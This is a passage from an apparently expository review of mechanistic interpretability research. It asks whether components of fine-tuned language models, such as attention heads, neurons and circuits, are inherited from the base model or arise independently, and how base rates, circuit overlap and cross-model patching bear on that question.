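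The method could help separate the preserved components of a fine-tuned model from the repurposed ones. This would involve calculating how much the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data each influence what a head does now. If almost all the influence comes from pretraining, the head probably kept an old function, whereas strong influence from the fine-tuning data would suggest that its function is new or has changed. The estimate would be incomplete, because the formula covers only direct effects on the head's own weights. An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so fine-tuning data that changed only the earlier head could alter what the induction head does without having any measured influence on it.

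## Convergence: similar components without common descent

Singh, Chen and their colleagues studied induction heads that all formed in networks trained from random weights. Training repeatedly produces such heads, so unrelated models can contain similar ones. This is convergence, and it means that similarity alone can't prove inheritance. How often convergence occurs depends on how we define "similar".

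Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish four kinds of sameness, each of which comes in degrees.

| Kind | Two networks are alike when they | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | give the same outputs for the same inputs | both predict the same next words |
| Algorithmic | reach the output by the same steps | both sort a list by the same method |
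| Representational | hold similar information | both keep track of how far into the text a word is |
| Implementation | have individual parts that do the same specialised job | both have a neuron for French |

One kind of similarity doesn't guarantee another. For example, Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two classifiers that give the same answers but check their conditions in opposite layers.

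### Attention to the preceding token

Trott tested how regularly one simple kind of head forms. He used nine seeds of Pythia in each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), which makes 36 models, all trained on the same data. He examined each at 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 steps. At each checkpoint he ran the model on sentences from ten English stories and calculated, for every head $h$, the average share of attention that a token gives to the token just before it:

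$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1).$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence, and $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. He then followed the highest score in each model.

In all four sizes that score rose sharply at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve that predicted the score from the training step alone explained 95% of the variation across all models and checkpoints ($R^2 = 0.95$). Part of that fit is easy to achieve, because the score is low in every model early on and high later, so any curve that rises at the right step will fit well. But the individual models also agreed closely, with an average correlation between two seeds' trajectories of 0.99 within a size and 0.95 across sizes. In larger models the score rose more steeply and slightly earlier, and it peaked higher.

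The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest models, the strongest head was usually in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, little was consistent except that such heads tended to be strongest in the middle layers. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so his experiment doesn't show how much they contributed to the models' predictions.

Similar developmental timing is therefore not evidence of common descent. Two fine-tunes of one base share a pretraining run, so their trajectories up to the base have a correlation of 1. Unrelated seeds already reach 0.99, so the correlation barely distinguishes the two cases.

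Some of the seeds may have had the same initialisation, since Tang and colleagues found two public Pythia models that shared one when they were supposed to have different ones. But a shared initialisation can't explain the agreement between sizes, because a model with 14 million weights and one with 410 million can't start from the same weights.

### One algorithm in different circuits

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by some number $n$. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. Small networks trained on this task looked for a while like a counterexample to convergence, because they solved it in different ways. Some transformers place each number on a circle and add the two angles (the "clock" method). Others average the two points on the circle (the "pizza" method), and a single network can use both. The networks also differed in how many frequencies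 they used, where a frequency is a way of winding the numbers around the circle. Transformers used a handful, while feed-forward networks with one hidden layer used all $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that these are all versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem splits a calculation into smaller ones. If an answer between 0 and 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5, it can only be 14. The exact form requires $n$ to have suitable factors, but networks also learn addition modulo primes such as 59, which have none.

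The approximate version works as follows.

1. Each neuron responds to an input number $i$ in a wave, $\cos(2\pi f(i-s)/n)$, with its own frequency $f$ and shift $s$.
2. The neuron is therefore active only for a certain group of possible answers. McCracken and colleagues call this group an approximate coset. Its members needn't be neighbours in ordinary counting order, but they are neighbours if one counts in steps of a size that depends on $f$.
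3. Neurons with other frequencies and shifts pick out other groups that also contain the right answer.
4. The output layer adds up the support for each candidate answer, and the right one gets the most.

For inputs $a$ and $b$, the support for a candidate $k$ from $m$ frequencies is

$$h(k)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f_\ell\,(k-a-b)}{n}\right).$$

Every cosine is 1 for the right answer. If $n$ is 59, an answer that is off by one scores 0.994 with a frequency of 1, nearly as high as the right answer, but −0.53 with a frequency of 20. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of random frequencies proportional to $\log n$ is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others. In the clock, pizza and feed-forward networks they trained for this comparison, the number of frequencies grew roughly with $\log n$.

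They also explain the networks that used every frequency, which had one hidden layer and received each input number as a fixed code. When McCracken and colleagues added more layers, or let the network learn its own code for the inputs, it used far fewer frequencies. The proofs assume that neurons follow simple waves, an assumption the experiments support for this task. It is still a conjecture that a similar account covers other kinds of group arithmetic.

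Two networks can thus share an algorithm but differ in their circuits. As with Lankester's hearts, whether they count as the same depends on the level of description, and so does how strongly their similarity supports common ancestry. If every network that learns modular addition uses the abstract algorithm, finding it in two of them is no evidence that they are related.

The specific frequencies a network uses could be much better evidence of inheritance. When $n$ is 59, there are 29 possible frequencies. If two unrelated networks each used four, and every set of four were equally likely, their sets would match about once in 23,751 cases. A lightly fine-tuned copy would probably keep the frequencies of its base.

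### Neurons that recur across seeds

Individual neurons recur much less often than the previous-token head does. Gurnee and colleagues took five GPT-2 models that differed in their random seed, ran them on 100 million tokens, and looked for the best match in the other four models for every neuron of the first. Searching for the best match inflates the correlations, so they repeated the search after mixing each layer's neurons at random, which destroys the individual neurons but keeps nearly all the information in the layer. Their measure is the difference between the two searches, averaged over the set $M$ of other models:

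$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{\,m}\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with real neurons, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with the mixed ones. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The proportion was about the same in Pythia-160M and reached 4.2% in GPT2-small.

Gurnee and colleagues admit that there is no principled reason to set the threshold at 0.5, and the choice matters a good deal. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with three thresholds on five small GPT-2 models at three points in training.

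| Excess correlation required | Recurring neurons at 100,000 steps | At 200,000 steps | At 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

More than 80% of the neurons that recurred at one checkpoint still did so at a later one.

The recurring neurons differ systematically from the rest. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of them have an obvious function, such as responding to one letter of the alphabet, to a comma in the previous token, or to medical text. They also tend to have large weights. Nandan and colleagues report that zeroing the recurring neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. This result is hard to believe, since the recurring neurons make up only about 5% of the total, and it needs replication. But if even a weaker version holds,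 the components that matter most are also the most likely to form independently. Researchers pay most attention to these components, so a resemblance they notice may be weaker evidence of inheritance than the average for all neurons suggests.

### Shared weight subspaces

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that independently trained networks converge in the weights themselves. They collected over 1,200 models. For each architecture, they stacked the weights from the same layer of different models, subtracted the average, and looked for a few directions that account for most of the remaining variation. Then they rebuilt individual models using only those directions and checked how well the rebuilt models still worked.

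Much of the collection can't support a claim about independently trained models. All 500 Mistral models are LoRA adapters for one base, and all 50 Llama 3 models are fine-tunes of another. Common descent could explain why their weights vary in similar ways. The 500 vision transformers came from Hugging Face without filtering, so an unknown number may share a pretrained ancestor.

Nine ResNet-50 image classifiers are a better test because each started from its own random weights and learned from a different set of images. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt five of these models, each from directions they had found without using that model. With enough directions to cover 80% of the variation, the rebuilt models averaged 77.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for the originals.

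This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the directions describe only kernels, the small grids of numbers that a classifier of this type slides across an image. A 3-by-3 kernel has nine numbers, so nine directions can reproduce any such kernel exactly, even a random one. Many kernels in a ResNet-50 are a single number, for which one direction is enough. The experiment may therefore show only that the kernels of trained networks tend to have certain simple spatial patterns. Kaushik and colleagues give this set of models a suitability score of 0.018, below the 0.2 they want for each layer. In another test, on 20 generators of 3D shapes that were also trained from scratch, rebuilding the models raised the average distance between their shapes and the true ones from 0.051 to 0.087.

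Their theory doesn't settle the matter either. One theorem shows that two independently trained networks end up with nearby subspaces, but it assumes that training selects the directions in which a layer's inputs vary most. They acknowledge that nobody has established this for ordinary networks.

Even if two models did share a subspace, that would be poor evidence that their components match. The models can combine the same few directions into entirely different neurons, just as two vectors in the same plane can be at right angles.

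### The dispute over universality

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues gave the strongest statement of the case for convergence, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that as models become more capable, their representations approach a single statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. As evidence, they reported that more capable vision and language models represent data more similarly.

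*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of this trend came from how researchers measure similarity. CKA gives unrelated representations a score above zero, and that score rises with layer width unless the number of inputs also grows. Researchers also tend to report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. More capable models are usually both wider and deeper, so their scores would rise even without any convergence.

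To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, so that its response to one picture was paired with the other model's response to an unrelated caption. They repeated the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including the search for the best pair of layers, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data could produce. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a more local measure, the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. They conclude that models increasingly place the same inputs close together, but that there is little evidence that their overall layouts match.

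In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) object to the explanation as well as the evidence. An umwelt is the part of the world that a given animal can perceive and act on. Bosch and colleagues argue that systems become alike where their constraints overlap, and a neural network's constraints include its data, architecture and objective. Photoreceptors evolved several times because different animals faced similar demands, which doesn't require a single best way of representing the world. If there were one, differences between systems should look like random error, but many are systematic. For example, image classifiers often rely on texture where people rely on shape. They allow that some representations may be universal, but expect most similarity to be partial. The dispute is about shared content, not format. A representation can be a single direction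 or spread over many, and either kind may be shared by many models or peculiar to one (*Xeno-Interpretability*, 2026).

The two sides hardly disagree about models that differ only in their seed, because such models share nearly every constraint. They disagree more about models with different data or architectures. If Huh and colleagues are right, convergence should increase with capability, so studies of small models will underestimate how often it occurs in large ones. If Bosch and colleagues are right, the unrelated models used for comparison should have the same architecture, data and objective as the models in question. A careful researcher would try to match all three, as well as size.

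A baseline of shuffled inputs, like one of random numbers, is too low to establish inheritance. Two unrelated models that both learned English would easily exceed it.

### Base rates

Independently seeded models show how often training produces a given component without inheritance. Suppose a researcher finds a component in a model of unknown origin that resembles one in a certain base. Let $p$ be the probability, before the comparison, that the model descends from that base. Let $s$ be the chance of finding such a likeness if it does, and $b$ the chance of finding it if it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of descent after finding the likeness is

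$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s+(1-p)\,b}.$$

The base rate is $b$. Take $p$ as 50% and $s$ as 95%, both invented for the example.

| Unrelated models with a similar component | Probability of descent after finding the likeness |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 6% | 94% |
| 30% | 76% |
| 90% | 51% |

The first two rows are roughly the rates for neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5. The last row might apply to a head that attends to the preceding token. Finding such a head in both models is almost no evidence that it was inherited, however similar the two heads look.

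To measure $b$, she has to apply the same search, inputs and threshold to the unrelated seeds. A few seeds give only a rough estimate. If none of nine has the component, the true rate could be as high as 28% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and the probability of descent could be as low as 77%.

Finding additional widespread components raises the probability of common descent slowly. Ten similarities, each with a base rate of 90%, would raise it only to 63%, and that assumes they are independent. An induction head needs a previous-token head to work, so finding both shouldn't count as two independent similarities.

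Details that training leaves to chance are much better evidence of descent. Suppose every unrelated model forms the head, is equally likely to form it in either of two layers, and has eight heads in each layer. Only one unrelated model in 16 will have the head in the same layer and position as the base. If the researcher finds it there, the probability of descent is 94%, compared with 49% if she knows only that both models have the head. Zhu and colleagues use the same principle when they test the numbering of units, and it fails in the same way if someone has shuffled the heads.

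Sometimes we already know from the records that a model is a fine-tune of the base model, but not whether fine-tuning preserved a component or erased it and formed a similar one. The base rate should then come from fine-tunes of a base model that lacked the component, as in the counterfactual test.

For most large models, neither kind of comparison is available. Trott names Pythia and OLMo 2 as suites suitable for such comparisons, and the OLMo twins that Zhu and colleagues compared were trained on only 18 billion tokens. Anyone studying a commercial model will usually have to use a base rate from much smaller models. That rate may be too low, since in Trott's data the timing of previous-token heads was more similar between larger models than between smaller ones.

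## Inherited circuits whose use changes after fine-tuning

Circuit studies usually start from a fine-tuned model whose base model is known. Researchers find the components that perform a task in the base model and check whether the same components still perform it in the fine-tuned model. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change how attention heads are numbered, so head 3 of layer 21 is easy to find in both models. It is harder to show that the head still has the same function, or that it matters as much as before.

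### Objects in boxes

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, keeps track of objects. Each prompt describes seven objects in seven labelled boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and ends with a query such as "Box F contains the". The model should continue with "apple". A random guess among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

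They found the circuit by path patching, a version of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another and leaves its other connections alone. They started with the heads that affect the output directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on backwards. The result was a set of 72 heads, counting a head again if it works at more than one place in the prompt. Information passes through four groups:

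1. Five Structure Readers collect information at the first mention of the box's label.
2. Twenty Position Detectors, at the label's second mention, establish where the object stands in the list.
3. Seven Position Transmitters carry that position to the last word of the prompt.
4. Forty Value Fetchers use the position to attend to the right object and copy it into the prediction.

To measure how much of the task these 72 heads perform, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average value. They then divided the accuracy of the circuit alone by that of the full model, a ratio called faithfulness. They also tested three fine-tuned models with only the same 72 heads active.

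| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of Llama's 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations with users | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 0% or 1%. This baseline is easy to beat, because switching off about 950 heads at random probably ruins a model for almost any task. Heads from the circuit for a different task would have been a stronger baseline.

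The original heads account for at most part of the improvement in the Goat row. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, but the gain was only 7 points with Llama's heads alone. Even those 7 points may come from the feed-forward layers, since Prakash and colleagues left all of them switched on.

The groups kept their roles after fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying a group's outputs from a source prompt into a target prompt. If the group carries a position, the model should name the object in the target prompt that has the same position as the right answer in the source prompt. The Position Detectors and Transmitters behaved this way in all four models. The Value Fetchers carried the object itself in all four, more reliably after fine-tuning. The Structure Readers are named for where they attend, and nobody has established what they do.

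### Were the extra heads new?

When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found a circuit of 175 heads in each model. Both circuits contained 54 of the 72 heads in Llama's circuit. They describe the larger circuits as approximate supersets of the original and conclude that fine-tuning added components.

Some of the difference in circuit size comes from choices Prakash and colleagues made. Path patching ranks heads by importance but doesn't set a cutoff. They kept the top 90 heads in Llama and the top 200 in the two fine-tuned models, then discarded those that contributed less than 1%. If they had started with 200 heads in Llama, they might have found a larger circuit there too.

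They also ran Goat's 175 heads alone in Llama, which had received no arithmetic training. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 66% for both the full model and the original 72 heads. So the extra heads, taken together, were already useful in the base model. Prakash and colleagues suspect that Llama also contains heads that work against the right answer, and that switching these off improves accuracy. Fine-tuning may have made the model use heads that could already do the task, or suppressed heads that interfered with it, and in neither case would the extra heads be new components.

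### Patching activations between models

To find out where the improvement arises, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They ran two models on the same prompt $x$ and copied the outputs of chosen heads from the fine-tune into the base:

$$h^{\text{Llama}}_{\ell,k}(x)\;\leftarrow\;h^{\text{Goat}}_{\ell,k}(x).$$

Here $h_{\ell,k}$ is the output of head $k$ in layer $\ell$. Llama finishes the computation with its own weights. If its accuracy rises, the copied outputs contained something that its own heads' outputs lacked.

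Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs raised Llama to the level of the fine-tunes. Copying those of the Position Transmitters also helped a good deal.

The first result doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the Value Fetchers themselves, because they come last in the circuit and their outputs reflect every earlier step. If fine-tuning had improved only the Position Detectors, Goat's Value Fetchers would still find the right object more often, and copying their outputs would still improve Llama's performance. The Position Transmitter result is more informative. Llama's own Value Fetchers did better when they received Goat's position information, so at least part of the improvement must arise before the last step. Copying a group's weights instead of its activations could separate changes in that group from changes earlier in the circuit, because the weights contain only the group's own changes.

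Patching of this kind works only if the two models use the same coordinates. Prakash and colleagues found this compatibility interesting because fine-tuning could have moved the same information into different directions. The compatibility fits Sweeney's finding that models with a common base keep nearly all the positions in their residual streams.

### Rewiring during fine-tuning

Llama-7B was already fairly good at the boxes task, and neither Goat nor FLoat had been trained on it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* for also studying tasks that the base model performs badly and the fine-tuned model was trained on. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA on five kinds of arithmetic problem. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, the base model was right 18% of the time, and a rank-32 LoRA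 raised this to about 80%.

They searched for the circuit before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it, treating the model as a network of nodes and edges. A node is a component such as an attention head, and an edge carries one node's output to the input of a later node. Each edge received the score

$$\left|(e_{\text{corr}}-e_{\text{clean}})^\top\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{e_k}L\right|.$$

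The edge carries the vector $e_{\text{clean}}$ on a normal problem and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on an altered one, such as one with a plus sign changed to a minus. The gradient is an average over $m=5$ points between the two vectors. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the edge carried $e_{\text{corr}}$ instead of $e_{\text{clean}}$. Wang and colleagues kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores, and the resulting circuits had faithfulness above 70% throughout.

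To measure how much the circuit changed, they averaged over successive checkpoints:

$$\Delta_S=\frac1n\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\frac{\Delta s_{t\to t+1}}{S_0},$$

where $\Delta s$ counts the nodes (or edges) that entered or left the circuit and $S_0$ is the number at the start. The rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, the early layers hardly changed, and the changes became smaller as training went on. Full fine-tuning gave a similar picture, as did two other models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B.

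Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by altering edges, and they contrast this with the boxes study by Prakash and colleagues. The two results are easier to reconcile than that contrast suggests, because Prakash and colleagues compared lists of heads, and the nodes persisted in Pythia too. Comparing the edges in Llama and Goat might have revealed just as much rewiring.

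Some of the difference between nodes and edges may also come from how they are counted. If a node belongs to the circuit whenever at least one of its edges does, then a head with nine of its ten edges replaced counts as one persistent node, nine lost edges and nine new ones.

An edge that enters the circuit isn't a new connection in the model, either. All the edges exist from the start, because every later layer can read what a head adds to the residual stream. How far head $a$ can influence what a later head $b$ looks for depends on the product

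$$W_V^{a}\,W_O^{a}\,W_Q^{b},$$

and fine-tuning can strengthen this by changing either head a little. By the historical criterion, the weights behind the edge are as old as the heads. Only the use of the edge may be new. As with Lankester's hearts, a fine-tune can inherit a set of heads without inheriting the circuit they now form.

### Overlap, cut-offs and backup heads

If two circuits consisted of $k_1$ and $k_2$ heads picked at random out of $N$, they would share $k_1k_2/N$ heads on average. Llama-7B has 1,024 heads, so its 40 Value Fetchers and Goat's 68 would share about 2.7 heads by chance, but they share 27. Over all four groups, Prakash and colleagues found 54 shared heads, compared with about 4 expected by chance, or about 8 if only half the layers were eligible.

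Random picks are a weak baseline, though, because some components contribute to nearly everything a model does. Wang and colleagues compared the circuits for different kinds of problem by counting the highest-scoring edges they shared.

| Circuits compared | Shared among the top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

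If a base model and its fine-tune shared half of their top 100 edges, they would be no more alike than these circuits for two different tasks, so a claim that a particular circuit persisted needs more overlap than that. Overlap also depends on the cut-off, and in the first row it falls from 51% to 36% as the list of top edges grows.

A fixed cut-off can also turn a small change in scores into a different circuit. Suppose a circuit has room for only one edge. In the base model, edge X scores 0.51 and edge Y scores 0.49, so the circuit contains X. After fine-tuning, X still scores 0.51 but Y scores 0.53, so the circuit contains Y instead. Comparing the two circuits shows one lost edge and one new one, although X's score didn't change and Y's rose by only 0.04. Comparing the scores directly would avoid this.

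It would also help to search the base model for the circuit twice, with different example problems, and measure how much the two results differ. Wang and colleagues did something similar. They altered between 10% and 90% of the problems, searched again, and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of edges (the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either). The circuits of the trained models were much more stable than those of a randomly initialised one. These figures could serve as a baseline for fine-tuning, since changes are evidence that fine-tuning reorganised the circuit only if they are larger than those caused by altering the examples.

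Backup heads, which take over a job only when the usual heads are missing, cause a different problem. Prakash and colleagues removed the Value Fetchers from each model's circuit and, separately, from the full model.

| Model | Value Fetchers removed | Full model before removal | Full model after removal | Circuit alone after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 40 | 66% | 19% | 0% |
| Goat-7B | 68 | 82% | 41% | 21% |
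| FLoat-7B | 68 | 82% | 51% | 8% |

FLoat still produced the right object half the time without any of the heads thought to fetch it. Either the search missed some Value Fetchers or backup heads compensated, and Prakash and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

A head's absence from a circuit is poor evidence that the model lacks a head with that ability. A head that appears in the circuit only after fine-tuning may have been a backup in the base model, and one that drops out may have become a backup. One can test the first possibility by removing the main heads from the base model and seeing whether the supposedly new head takes over. Head-removal experiments by Singh and colleagues suggest that such backups are common.

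### Components that survive but stop being used

Nobody knows the true circuit of a model like Llama-7B, so the results of a circuit search can't be checked against it. Samyak Jain and colleagues worked around this in a 2023 study by using transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles written programs into weights, so they knew the mechanism in advance. Prakash and colleagues summarise the study as finding that fine-tuning rarely altered the capabilities a model started with. This agrees with the boxes study, but a compiled transformer is much tidier than a trained one, and Prakash and colleagues consider their own models closer to real language tasks.

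A capability can survive fine-tuning and still have no effect on the output. Suppose a ReLU neuron promotes insulting words. On hostile text, its weights give $w\cdot x=3$ and its bias is −1, so its activation is 2. Fine-tuning then changes only the earlier layers, so the neuron keeps the base model's weights and bias, but the same text now gives $w\cdot x=0.5$. Adding the bias gives −0.5, so the activation is 0 and the neuron no longer promotes those words.

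Training a model to avoid toxic answers could in principle bypass a neuron that promotes them and leave the neuron itself intact. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, adjusts a model to favour the better of two answers. It rewards the change in output, which can come from either bypassing the neuron or erasing it. A circuit search on the fine-tuned model would miss a bypassed neuron, but comparing the weights of the two models would show that it is intact. To test whether the rest of the circuit also survives, a researcher can use cross-model patching, which copies the neuron's activation from the base model into the fine-tuned one. If the toxic answers return, the later layers still respond to the neuron as before.

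### The wrong parent

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compares the circuits that two models of the same size use to judge whether a script in PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, is malicious. The models are Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, an assistant for cybersecurity work, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's general assistant.

The evidence for the first model comes from 293 pairs of scripts. Each pair has one harmless and one malicious script that share suspicious-looking commands. Patching the route from head 11 of layer 0 to three heads in layer 12 reduced the model's average margin in favour of "malicious" from about 4.71 to 1.10 and changed the final verdict in 87 pairs. The comparison between the models uses a subset of 74 pairs.

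| | Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Early head | layer 0, head 11 | layer 0, head 11 |
| Strongest late head | layer 12, head 15 | layer 12, head 28 |
| Other heads in the main late group | 4, 5 and 28 | 3 and 4 |
| Verdicts changed by patching the narrow route | 24 of 74 | 11 of 74 |
| Verdicts changed by patching a broader group | about 25 of 74 | 36 of 74 |

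In Foundation-Sec, the narrow route accounts for nearly the whole effect. In Llama, patching more heads more than triples the number of changed verdicts, so the function is spread across more heads. Fetterman concludes that Foundation-Sec inherited the route from Llama, and that security training concentrated it in fewer heads and made head 15 the main head instead of head 28.

The developers' reports give a different lineage. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) made Foundation-Sec-8B by training the Llama 3.1 8B base, not Meta's assistant, on about 5 billion tokens of cybersecurity text (*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*). Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) then turned that model into an assistant (*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*). Fetterman's background section gives the same lineage, but the rest of the paper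 treats Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base. Meta presumably made its assistant from the Llama 3.1 8B base too. If so, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is more like an aunt of Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct than its parent, and Foundation-Sec can't have inherited anything from it.

Both models may still have inherited the route from their common ancestor, and the heads they share make this plausible. If each model's main late group were a random pick from the 32 heads in layer 12, the two groups would share two or more heads only about 3.5% of the time. But the base's weights could also have made head 11 of layer 0 the easiest one to recruit, and each model's later training might then have recruited it separately. Looking for the route in the Llama 3.1 8B base would show which explanation is right.

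The same test would show which fine-tuned model changed. Comparing the two fine-tuned models with each other can't show this, because either could have changed. If head 28 leads in the base, the shift happened during the training that produced Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, and testing Foundation-Sec-8B would show whether the cybersecurity text or the assistant training caused it. If head 15 leads in the base, Foundation-Sec kept the original arrangement and Meta's training produced the shift.

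A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so Kassianik and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt when they tested their base model. A different prompt might engage different heads, so a researcher comparing models would have to use the same examples for all of them.

### Interpretive equivalence

Two models could also perform a task using the same algorithm but with different heads. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without having to identify it. In the paper, an interpretation is a description of the algorithm a model uses, and its implementations are all the models that fit the description. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

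Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be the sets of implementations of two interpretations, and let $d$ measure how far apart two implementations are. The distance between the interpretations is

$$\max\Big(\sup_{F\in I_1}\inf_{G\in I_2}d(F,G),\ \sup_{G\in I_2}\inf_{F\in I_1}d(F,G)\Big).$$

This measure is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other set. The result depends on how detailed the interpretations are. If an interpretation specifies only the correct output for each input, every model that performs the task implements it, so all such models are equivalent.

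Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva approximate the comparison:

1. Find the components of each model that lie outside its circuit for the task. Alter some of them at random to make two variants of model A and two of model B. The variants should still use the original algorithm.
2. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their activations. The distance between two variants is the error that remains after the best linear mapping from one set of activations to the other, in both directions.
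3. Check whether the first variant of A is at least as close to the second variant of A as it is to a variant of B. Make the same check starting from B. Each yes adds 1 to a count $s$.
4. Repeat this $n$ times and calculate the score, which they call congruity:
$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

If the two models can't be told apart, each check comes out yes about half the time, so $s/n$ and congruity are both about 1. If variants of one model are always closer to each other, $s/n$ is 2 and congruity is 0. With 10 rounds and 12 yes answers out of 20, congruity would be 0.8.

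Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between models with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between models with different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting models and counting models. The score thus seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are.

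Across GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, average congruity on the task of naming the recipient in a sentence was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two families. This matches earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

High congruity is not evidence of inheritance, because Pythia models of different sizes show it despite having no common ancestor. Like CKA, the test gives the same result when activations are reordered or rotated, so it discards evidence that could reveal descent.

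For a fine-tuned model with a known base, Sun and Toneva's method could test whether the model still performs the task as its base did, which ancestry alone does not show. Low congruity would suggest that it now performs the task differently, even if every head involved descends from the base. The result would depend on the circuit search in the first step. If the search wrongly leaves out a working head, altering that head may change the algorithm, in which case the variants would no longer represent the model they came from.

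## New components: what fine-tuning adds

If a circuit search misses a working head in the base model and then finds it in the fine-tuned model, the head will look new. A claim that fine-tuning added a component can therefore refer to three different situations.

| Situation in the base model | What fine-tuning did | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No similar component exists | Created one | A search that reliably finds such components finds none |
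| A similar component exists but is inactive on the relevant inputs | Gave it a new trigger | Activating it artificially in the base produces the behaviour |
| A similar component exists and is active, but the search missed it | Little or nothing | A better search finds it |

Only a component with no counterpart in the base is new in the strict sense. Even then, its weights usually descend from the base's.

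Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) test for an inactive component in *Delta-Crosscoder*. After finding a direction that seems to control a behaviour in a fine-tuned model, they add it to the base model's activations. If the base model then shows the behaviour, its later layers were already able to respond to that direction, and fine-tuning mainly had to supply a trigger. But this wouldn't show that the base model ever produces the direction by itself.

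### False chat-only features

When a crosscoder compares a base model with its chat version, some features have a decoder vector of almost zero length in the base. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that fine-tuning often did not create these features.

They compared the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with the same layer of its chat version. For each feature they calculated the relative decoder norm

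$$\Delta=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d^{chat}\|-\|d^{base}\|}{\max(\|d^{chat}\|,\|d^{base}\|)}\right).$$

A feature counted as chat-only if $\Delta$ was between 0.9 and 1.0, shared if it was between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it was between 0 and 0.1. The base direction of a chat-only feature is therefore at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. For a shared feature, the shorter direction is at least four fifths as long as the longer one.

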